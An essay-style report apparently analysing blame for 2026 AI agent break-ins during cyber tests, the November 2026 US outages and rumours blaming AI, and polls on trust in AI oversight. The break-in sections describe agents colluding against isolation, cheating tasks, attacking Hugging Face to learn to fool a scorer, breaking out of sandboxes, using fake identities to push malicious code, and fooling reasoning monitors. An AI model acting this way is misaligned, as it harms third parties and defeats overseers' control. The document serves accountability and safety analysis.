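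Whoever fired at Gibson's door did so on purpose and bears most of the blame for that attack. A speaker shares the blame for an attack if he called for violence, or if he could foresee it and had a duty to prevent it. Warning that AI may cause extinction and asking for a treaty does not meet that standard. Telling a large audience that a few named people are about to murder everyone comes much closer, because the speaker can foresee that one listener in a million will take it as an instruction. Campaigners who believe the danger is extinction therefore have to reject violence plainly and often. PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, has a written policy of doing so.

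## Blame for the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that agents they were testing had broken into the computers of real organisations. Nobody disputes that the agents took part, so the argument is about how to divide the blame among the agents, the developers that trained and tested them, and a contractor that ran some of the tests.

The largest break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Models from Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal.

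### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own. Hugging Face was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI is also a Hugging Face customer, which may have softened the tone.

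OpenAI's fullest explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", but it also lists the company's own failures. OpenAI had run the agents without the safeguards that protect its public products. It had given them 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. In training, some agents had earned rewards by getting around the limits of their test environment, which may have taught them to do it again.

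METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because the test was faulty. They soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

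The agents caused the break-in. Whether they can deserve blame for it depends on the condition Malle and colleagues set, that an agent must understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Some of the evidence suggests that these agents did. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then carried on after a different agent posted "GO". But a language model has learned from a great many human arguments, and it can produce an objection without being guided by it. Blaming the agents would also achieve little, since only OpenAI could retrain the model or lock it away. (It locked it away.)

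Blaming a named model is also difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, took part in the attack, but Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, put its share of the activity at roughly 5% in a shorter post with the same title. An unreleased research model did most of the rest, so a customer who boycotts Sol over the attack is targeting the right company but mostly blaming the wrong model.

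OpenAI had the clearest obligation to prevent the attack, because it built the agents, chose the test and ran both on its own systems. It also had several chances to do so. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the timeline in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

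| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service and testing resumed |
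| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests, and traced the attack to them on 20 July |

OpenAI already had a system that monitors what agents write while they reason, but did not run it on this test. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

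Under the path model, OpenAI deserves most of the blame because it was obliged to prevent the break-ins and could have done so. By early July it had seen unauthorised internet access, seen agents communicate when they should not have, and lost a service because of their activity. In OpenAI's defence, the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and warnings seem clearer in hindsight. An on-call engineer who stopped a test at every odd alert would also interrupt many tests.

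### The tests run by Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

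The tests took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that checks AI models for security risks. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and that it should break into a fictional target, but the internet connection was open. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model Opus 4.7 took data from that company. Another model, Mythos 5, put malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the organisation was real.

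Irregular said it had provided internet access "unintentionally" and blamed the choice of name on "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Meta's Muse Spark model had broken into another company during a test, and a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). An OpenAI model had also escaped during Irregular's tests, separately from the Hugging Face attack.

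Irregular deserves a real share of the blame. It should have kept its tests closed and checked that the companies it invented did not really exist, which it says it normally does. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that blocking the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular replied that some tests need a controlled connection, because real attackers have internet access and an unrealistic test can miss a dangerous ability. That is a good argument for a planned, monitored connection, but nobody had planned this one.

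Meta's statement doesn't mention what Meta could have done. A developer that sends out a powerful model with its safeguards switched off can check the connection beforehand and read the records afterwards. Anthropic admitted that both it and Irregular could have done more of this. Anthropic's earliest known break-in was in January, but it found none until July. Hiring a contractor gives a company what Hood calls an agency strategy for avoiding blame, and Meta used it. Anthropic could have used the same excuse, but wrote that it was making its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

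In July, however, Anthropic also gave an explanation that was convenient for it. It said the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. The harness is the software around a model that lets it act. By this account, Claude had reasonably believed what it was told.

Anthropic later withdrew much of that. In a longer assessment, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote about them. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the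 exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped by itself continued in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop was partly luck.

Anthropic now faults its models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. This shifts some blame from Irregular to Anthropic, which trained the models, because a more careful model would have stopped even with the connection open. The July account persisted in the press. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the new assessment but still attributed the incidents to a test environment that had misled the model.

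Some of the victims had weak defences. Anthropic's models got in partly through poor passwords, and OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. A company owes its customers decent security, so they may have a complaint against it, but it has no duty to protect a developer from the developer's own test. Blame leakage could do damage here if a court assigns part of the agent's share of the blame to the organisation it broke into.

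Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident. Ahmed (2026) reports in *‘Going rogue’* that during the institute's tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused. The institute disclosed this itself, and described it as the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". But it was also running the test, so it was partly responsible for containing the agents. Its precautions fell short, and its officials may one day have to judge OpenAI's.

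### "Rogue AI" as an alibi

Many people think the phrase "rogue AI" helps companies escape blame. Ahmed argues that if the public believes agents act autonomously, their developers' responsibility "dissipates". He quotes Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, deployer, business client and user each blame someone else.

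Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink", meaning that blame placed on it never reaches anyone else. In her view, OpenAI should have described the Hugging Face attack as a crime committed with a weapon it had made, but instead presented its agents as a mysterious creature that it needed more resources to control. This account also advertises the product, since a reputation for building something frighteningly capable does little harm to a company about to sell shares.

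A good example of what she fears came in April, when a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that most headlines called the agent rogue. It had broken its written rules, but it had also found a credential in an unrelated file that let it delete everything, and the cloud service did not require confirmation. The case resembles that of the invented dental practice whose manager blamed an agent for her own lack of backups.

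The most powerful person to take this side is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition. Asked about the Australian portal at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Ferguson said he would "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. He said companies had claimed that agents broke loose, but the records showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) also quotes him comparing AI to a hammer: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

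Ferguson is right that the companies should answer for these break-ins, but his reason only fits some of them. It fits Anthropic's tests fairly well, because Anthropic told Claude to break into something and set no limits on where it could look. It fits the Hugging Face break-in badly, because OpenAI told its agents to attack programs inside a test, and METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it was outside their task. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions, so outsiders cannot check them. But METR's investigators used AI tools to help them read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and found nothing like an order to attack Hugging Face. In the remarks quoted by Townhall and by CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, Ferguson did not name the cases he had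 in mind.

His reason also creates a problem, because if a developer is liable for giving the order, it has a defence when it can prove it gave none. Carro and Lagnado's readers blamed a user far less when the AI system had chosen the crime. A dog's owner has to pay for a bite without anyone pretending that he ordered it or that the dog is a tool. OpenAI can be liable on the same basis, because it kept a dangerous system, knew something about how it behaved and failed to contain it.

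Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that consumer protection law covers what a company's autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not. Those laws generally require that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

### Why investigators describe what the agents did

According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigators should establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour. METR then wants them to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

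The Anthropic incidents are the best argument for this. If everyone had settled for "misconfiguration", Irregular would have closed the connection and the matter would have ended there. Inspecting the network would not have revealed the problems found in the models and their monitors. The second assessment found that Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs of a simulated version of the test, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

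Describing how an agent behaved does not excuse its developer. The NTSB explained second by second how Uber's software failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg, and the explanation made Uber look worse. When OpenAI reports that its training rewarded agents for breaking out of their limits, it is describing its own conduct. The "misconfiguration" explanation, in which the model behaves reasonably and a contractor makes a mistake, can also be an excuse, because it protects the product that Anthropic sells.

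The reply requires an investigation that covers the company as thoroughly as the agents, and METR's did not. OpenAI limited the work to a few weeks of events and to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which left out the adequacy of its safeguards and the quality of its own response. Three investigators spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. METR disclosed all this. It also admitted that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

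Houser dismisses the investigators as "true believers" whom OpenAI hired. "Hired" is misleading, and the investigators' views about the future of AI do not make them wrong about what is in a log. The investigation's limited scope is a much better objection. The public has a detailed independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's own account of what OpenAI did. Readers could easily conclude that the agents alone explained the break-ins, even though METR never said so. The NTSB can demand documents and question managers, but nobody investigating the break-ins had that power until law enforcement became involved.

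### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two named models also became unavailable to the public in 2026, for reasons other than the break-ins. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days in June cannot have been a response to anger over the break-ins, because the public first heard of one on 16 July.

Afterwards, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI made the decision itself, reportedly because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. The same kind of fault had led agents to Hugging Face. There was no boycott or campaign against the model, and one was unlikely because nobody outside the company was using it.

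Public hostility therefore does not seem to have directly caused the shelving. Political pressure may have contributed indirectly, since a company under several investigations has more to lose from another escape. Either way, the decision was about risk, and OpenAI could make it without settling who was to blame for what happened in July. However, OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself, so outsiders have to trust it on all three.

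### The political response

State officials acted first, with Alabama's attorney general subpoenaing OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack and others asking it to preserve documents, Axios reported. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, at which people from the AI companies and some who had recently left them testified, KSAT reported.

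At the end of September the public learned that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their products pose to consumers and to safety. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, adds that the agency was preparing to request documents and testimony from executives. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it did not begin as a reaction to the break-ins.

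In April, Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should not be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). As a commissioner in 2024, he had opposed penalising Rytr for the possibility that other people would use its writing tool to produce fake reviews. His position in Austin is consistent with that, because OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He also distrusts AI companies that now support regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, and Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* takes its title from his comment about them. Brinsa notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and no court has yet ruled that a developer is liable for a break-in of this kind.

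The companies' tone had changed since the spring, when OpenAI's head of global affairs was blaming "doomers" for the public mood. OpenAI now wrote that the attack "should never have occurred". Admissions are easy to make, and Hood would count them among the presentational strategies, but the companies also took more demanding measures. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run and began to require monitoring for any test in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble.

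Penalties could easily fall hardest on the companies that report break-ins. The two organisations Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything and might never have known without Anthropic's search. A developer that expects a subpoena for every incident it reports has a reason not to search. In Austin, Ferguson suggested that the FTC could use its existing power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches. Using that power against AI developers would make staying silent about a break-in riskier than reporting it, though a company that never searched would still have nothing to disclose.

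## The November 2026 outages and the rumour that AI caused them

AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. In November, a run of technical failures disrupted flights, email and bank payments in the United States, and a rumour spread that AI was responsible for those too. Most of the rumour appears to be false.

### The ground stop of 13 November

The worst failure was at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. At 3:36 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, radar and radio became unreliable at the centres that guide planes across the country, according to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*. At 3:54 the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which kept planes from taking off. About 3,500 were already in the air, and controllers brought them down using the equipment that still worked. (CBS News' *A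 timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* gives 3:36 as the time of the order itself.)

At 4:16 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed "a communication issue" in a post on X. At 5:00 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters there was no sign of a threat to the country and the government was still looking for the cause. They arrived more than half an hour late for a 7:45 press briefing. Officials told CBS News the two men had not wanted to interrupt the repair. The FAA lifted the stop at 8:15. When reporters asked what had been different that day, Duffy said his staff were still working on it.

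The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, including 9,082 by major airlines, and said the ground stop did not cause all of them, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. News reports often gave a lower total from the flight-tracking company FlightAware, such as the 9,132 in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

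By the weekend Duffy could describe roughly what had happened. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, had been replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A new router there began sending out about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Replacement equipment that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier also malfunctioned. The flood of data overwhelmed older machines and disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked both sites and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

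### What investigators have found since

On 30 November L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router, made worse by the recent switch to fibre. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress an account more critical of the company the next day. He said an L3Harris technician had tried to install the equipment on 21 October and failed. When the technician returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line that he did not know about kept him from configuring the router properly. He forced the change through, and the backup copper line flooded the network. On 2 December Duffy blamed L3Harris for misconfiguring the router and monitoring the network badly, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

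The three accounts agree fairly well on the mechanism but not on who was at fault. "Incompatibility" suggests a flaw that nobody could have foreseen, which suits L3Harris, while the FAA benefits from the account of a forced installation because it suggests a careless contractor. Under the path model both deserve blame. L3Harris had already failed once at the same site, and the FAA had a duty to supervise it, which Duffy admitted it had not done "to the level we should have". The technician could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, since he was the nearest human to a network that one bad installation should never have been able to bring down.

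Officials also blamed the age of the equipment. President Trump called the system "ancient", and Bedford said it had been broken for 25 years and that this was "all of our fault", a good example of what Weaver called circling the wagons. They were partly right, because old machines failed under the load, but a new router had created that load. They also had something to gain, because days before the ground stop the administration was asking Congress for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control, and afterwards it asked for $50 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that Trump saw a "silver lining" in lawmakers' new willingness to pay.

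### The AI tool behind the rumour

The rumour started because the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres on 10 November, three days before the ground stop. The tool's first use had also coincided with an outage. The FAA began using it on 21 September at three airports around Washington, and on the same day a communications failure stopped flights across the Northeast. Representative Don Beyer urged the FAA to suspend the tool, as The Daily Beast's *Trump Transportation Goon Suffers Humiliating Airport Crisis* reported. A severed cable in New Jersey had caused the failure, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026).

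SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules and staffing, to predict where traffic will build up. Specialists at an office near Washington review its suggestions and pass them to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers. Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, adds that local facilities can reject the suggestions. A bad prediction could delay planes or send them on longer routes, but it is hard to see how one could interrupt radar in 17 centres.

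Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART had affected that day's events, and its maker, Air Space Intelligence, also denied a link. Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026) pointed out at the time that both denials came from the tool's buyer and seller. Better evidence has appeared since. L3Harris blamed the routers after its own investigation, even though Duffy was publicly accusing it of incompetence and it would have gained a great deal by blaming somebody else's AI system. The network also recovered when engineers dealt with the routers.

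### How the rumour grew

Kasperson's theory of social amplification, which holds that people who relay news of a risk can magnify it, fits the rumour well. The signal was already strong because the failures came so close together. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, the day before the ground stop. Workday, which runs payroll for many employers, had trouble on the 13th, Chase bank and United Airlines on the 16th, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) on the 17th. Each failure made the next look like part of a pattern, and more than half of the social media posts about Chase's outage linked it to others. Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, recorded more that week than in any other week of the past year, though older records show that such weeks have happened before.

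Travellers often suspected an attack first. Maxine Gustafson, a physician assistant stuck in Chicago, wondered about a cyberattack and said "we don't have control over a lot of this stuff", according to CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026). Her remark fits Rothschild's finding that people who feel helpless look for an enemy, although she did not accuse anyone.

Because explanations came slowly, people had time to come up with their own. On the second day of Microsoft's outage, the number of speculative posts nearly tripled. L3Harris took 17 days to publish a cause for the FAA's failure, while anyone could look up SMART's launch date at once. Early denials did not help much. In *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026), Bri Frost, who works for a cybersecurity firm, said that companies almost always rule out a cyberattack before they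 have finished investigating, and that people trust them less for it even if they are right. But saying nothing would have made officials look worse. Mullin's first answer, that he had no sign of an attack and did not yet know the cause, was about as good as the facts allowed.

Then Mullin amplified the rumour himself. On Monday 16 November he told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of his own department, had told him the outages were unrelated and showed no sign of an attack. He then passed on a theory from an unnamed man he described as "very smart with tech", who blamed "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the theory, programs that write and repair their own code were setting off changes that older systems could not handle. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me". IBTimes UK's *Markwayne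 Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) noted that he named no such program.

Mullin, the cabinet member responsible for the country's cyber defences, was now making the same guess that people had been trading online, and it contradicted what Duffy had been saying about the ground stop. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly said she had "zero faith" in Mullin (Backus, 2026, *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark*). Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, asked for "some facts before just saying stuff". The White House soon put other officials forward in Mullin's place, according to a Politico report quoted in The Contrarian's *Americans Are Furious at Trump* (2026).

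The summer's break-ins by AI agents made the rumour easier to believe. In November the FBI also warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven tool that criminals had used to go from picking a target to controlling its systems in under three hours, so it was reasonable to suspect an AI attack on 13 November. But a similar fear had proved wrong before, though few passengers would have remembered it. When the FAA grounded flights nationwide in January 2023, many people feared a cyberattack, until the agency found that contract workers had deleted some files.

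The effects then spread beyond aviation. False warnings of a national blackout circulated, and shoppers bought so much water, batteries and long-lasting food at Costco that analysts raised their target for its share price from $1,100 to $1,150, according to The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust*.

It is unclear how many people blamed AI. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), a poll from the following week, found that two-thirds of Americans thought major outages had become more frequent and 65% were worried about large cyberattacks. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* gives a headline figure of 46% who thought the failures were no coincidence. Conservative HQ's *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?* describes these people as believing in a coordinated cyberattack, which would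 not need AI.

### How much of it was bots

PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media, examined posts about six of the outages. Accounts it suspected of being automated wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories (Sabin, 2026, *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*). The share was 26% for Microsoft's outage and 31% for Bank of America's.

Bots write a lot of posts about everything, so these numbers are less alarming than they sound. It is more useful to compare conspiratorial posts with other posts about the same event. Sabin gives that comparison only for Workday, where suspected bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts and 27% of the rest. Of every 100 conspiratorial posts about Workday, accounts that looked human wrote 66. If bots had been no more common there than in other posts about Workday, they would have added about 24 posts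 to those 66, not 34. The unusual bot activity therefore accounts for about 10 posts in 100, and about two-thirds of the posts would have remained without any bots.

This probably understates the bots' influence somewhat, because PeakMetrics counted posts, not readers. Its spokesperson said most of the bot activity was meant to game the platforms' algorithms. A topic that bots push up the rankings reaches people who then write about it themselves. The firm also saw some foreign influence but could not say how much.

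The figures are even less informative about AI. The conspiracy theories PeakMetrics identified were about linked outages, cyberattacks and cover-ups. Sabin doesn't give a separate number for posts that blamed AI, or the share of posts about the ground stop that came from bots. A commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes beyond this evidence when it says bots spread theories that AI was to blame. The belief that the outages were connected also extended beyond bots and cranks. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if they were unconnected.

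### Three different claims about AI

People who said that AI caused the outages could have meant that an AI system had attacked the computers, that the FAA's planning tool had failed, or that AI had found so many security flaws that engineers broke things while rushing to fix them. The evidence for each claim is very different.

There is no public evidence of an attack by AI or anyone else. Al-Aqidi reports in *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* that officials at a congressional hearing on 18 November, including the FBI's deputy director, said they had found no sign of a coordinated cyberattack or of any connection between the outages. The claim about SMART conflicts with everything investigators have published about the routers. If those findings hold, both accusations are false.

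The claim about hurried repairs is much stronger. AI tools now find flaws in old software very quickly, and attackers with tools like ARTEX can quickly exploit a flaw once it is known. According to the Cato Institute, AI found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, in October 2026, and many sites deliberately went offline while engineers fixed it. Senator Mark Warner said the November outages appeared to come from the same pressure to patch many systems at once, but the published explanations support this for only some of the outages.

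| Outage | Explanation given | Link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A network change exposed a problem from an earlier upgrade | None reported |
| FAA, 13 November | Faulty router installation | None; the copper line was due to be discontinued |
| Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Claimed by the Cato Institute for the banks, but Chase mentioned only a bug |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Equipment problems | None reported |
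| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | None reported |
| NSA, 17 November | Software patch | Claimed by the Cato Institute |

The NSA's failure is the best case, because Al-Aqidi also attributes it to a patch. Even there, AI would be a cause of the outage but wouldn't deserve blame, because finding the flaw was useful. If anyone was at fault, it was whoever installed the patch without enough testing, and they may not have had time for more because attackers were only hours behind. Mullin's theory differs in that the AI itself makes the damaging repair, and nobody has identified an outage that fits it.

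The travellers who suspected AI were mostly mistaken rather than scapegoating, since they gained little from blaming it. Boris Johnson, by contrast, blamed an algorithm in 2020 to protect his government. Most officials in 2026 insisted that AI had not caused the outages, and they benefited instead from blame placed on a contractor and old equipment.

### What false blame does to policy

The Cato Institute warns that people who reflexively blame AI push politicians towards heavy-handed regulation or bans. Such rules, it argues, could take away the tools that find flaws before criminals do, and so lead to more outages. The argument is serious, because a ban passed in anger over a router would not have fixed the router and might have left the PHP flaw for someone malicious to find. A false accusation can also outlast the event that produced it, as in the English housing dispute of 2020, when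 MPs attacked an unrelated formula as another "mutant algorithm".

The Cato Institute does not name any rule or bill that came out of the November rumour. In the hearings that followed, lawmakers asked about contractors, supervision and money. The harm the institute fears is still a prediction, made by an organisation that usually opposes regulation.

Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, blames the technology companies and the government for the public's disbelief. The companies had spent years telling people that AI was immensely powerful and dangerous. The administration liked to boast about using it, and published a fact sheet praising SMART three days before the ground stop. When something broke, official updates appeared on social networks full of fake accounts and AI-generated rubbish. In her view, people could hardly be expected to conclude that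 AI had nothing to do with it.

She is largely right about why people were ready to believe the rumour, and her argument resembles Glick's point that a scapegoat has to look powerful enough to have done the damage. Her argument is a much better excuse for a stranded passenger than for Mullin, who had his own agency's assessment. Greenwood also thought cuts to technical staff were more likely than AI to have caused the ground stop. Investigators have not established that, though Duffy told senators that it was hard to hire people with the right skills.

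Her view and the Cato Institute's are compatible, because false blame can lead to bad rules even if the companies brought it on themselves. But the two views imply different remedies, since telling people to calm down will not work if they have good reasons for their distrust.

Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, asked for briefings for both chambers of Congress. Pete Buttigieg, Duffy's predecessor, demanded "an honest accounting" of the money already approved and of how repair work had brought down the whole system. The case for an independent inquiry is strong, because the two organisations most likely to be at fault ran the early investigation. FAA staff examined the routers at an L3Harris laboratory. After Duffy testified on 2 December, his department asked its Inspector General, an internal watchdog with some independence, to investigate. But the concerns in Duffy's memo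 were all about L3Harris's performance, although he had just admitted that the FAA supervised the company poorly.

The rumour may also have made fair questions about SMART easier to dismiss. On 13 October, a month before the ground stop, House Democrats asked Congress's auditors to examine the tool. They complained that air traffic controllers had almost no say in its design and little training in its use, according to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. That complaint still needs an answer, even though a faulty router in Arkansas caused the ground stop.

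## Public trust and the legitimacy of oversight decisions at the end of 2026

In November 2026, officials said that AI had nothing to do with the outages, but some Americans did not believe them. Most Americans wanted stricter oversight of AI that autumn, but few trusted the politicians who would have to provide it or the companies subject to it.

### Whom Americans trust to oversee AI

In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% supported making AI developers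 meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

Polls in October 2026 found that most Americans want more regulation of AI, including most of those who love the technology or use it every day. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), from a Democratic-leaning polling project, put support for more regulation at 66%, up from 60% in December 2025. Support was 57% among people who said they love AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, in which 76% thought the government was doing "too little" to regulate AI, including 73% of those who use it every day.

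"More regulation" and "too little" could refer to almost any rule, so these answers are weak evidence that the public supports a particular bill. Quinnipiac's question is better because it mentions a downside, though respondents couldn't know how large it would be.

Trust in the companies is low. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had "not so much". A Pew Research Center survey on 16–23 November found that 33% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for the military, 52% for journalists and 32% for elected officials. The one-point gap between technology leaders and elected officials is too small to matter, although Pew's summary describes technology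 leaders as rated below the other groups. Pew's interviews began during the outages, which may have lowered the ratings.

Trust in government is not much higher. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In January 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. That figure had been much the same since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so the distrust is not only a reaction to Trump.

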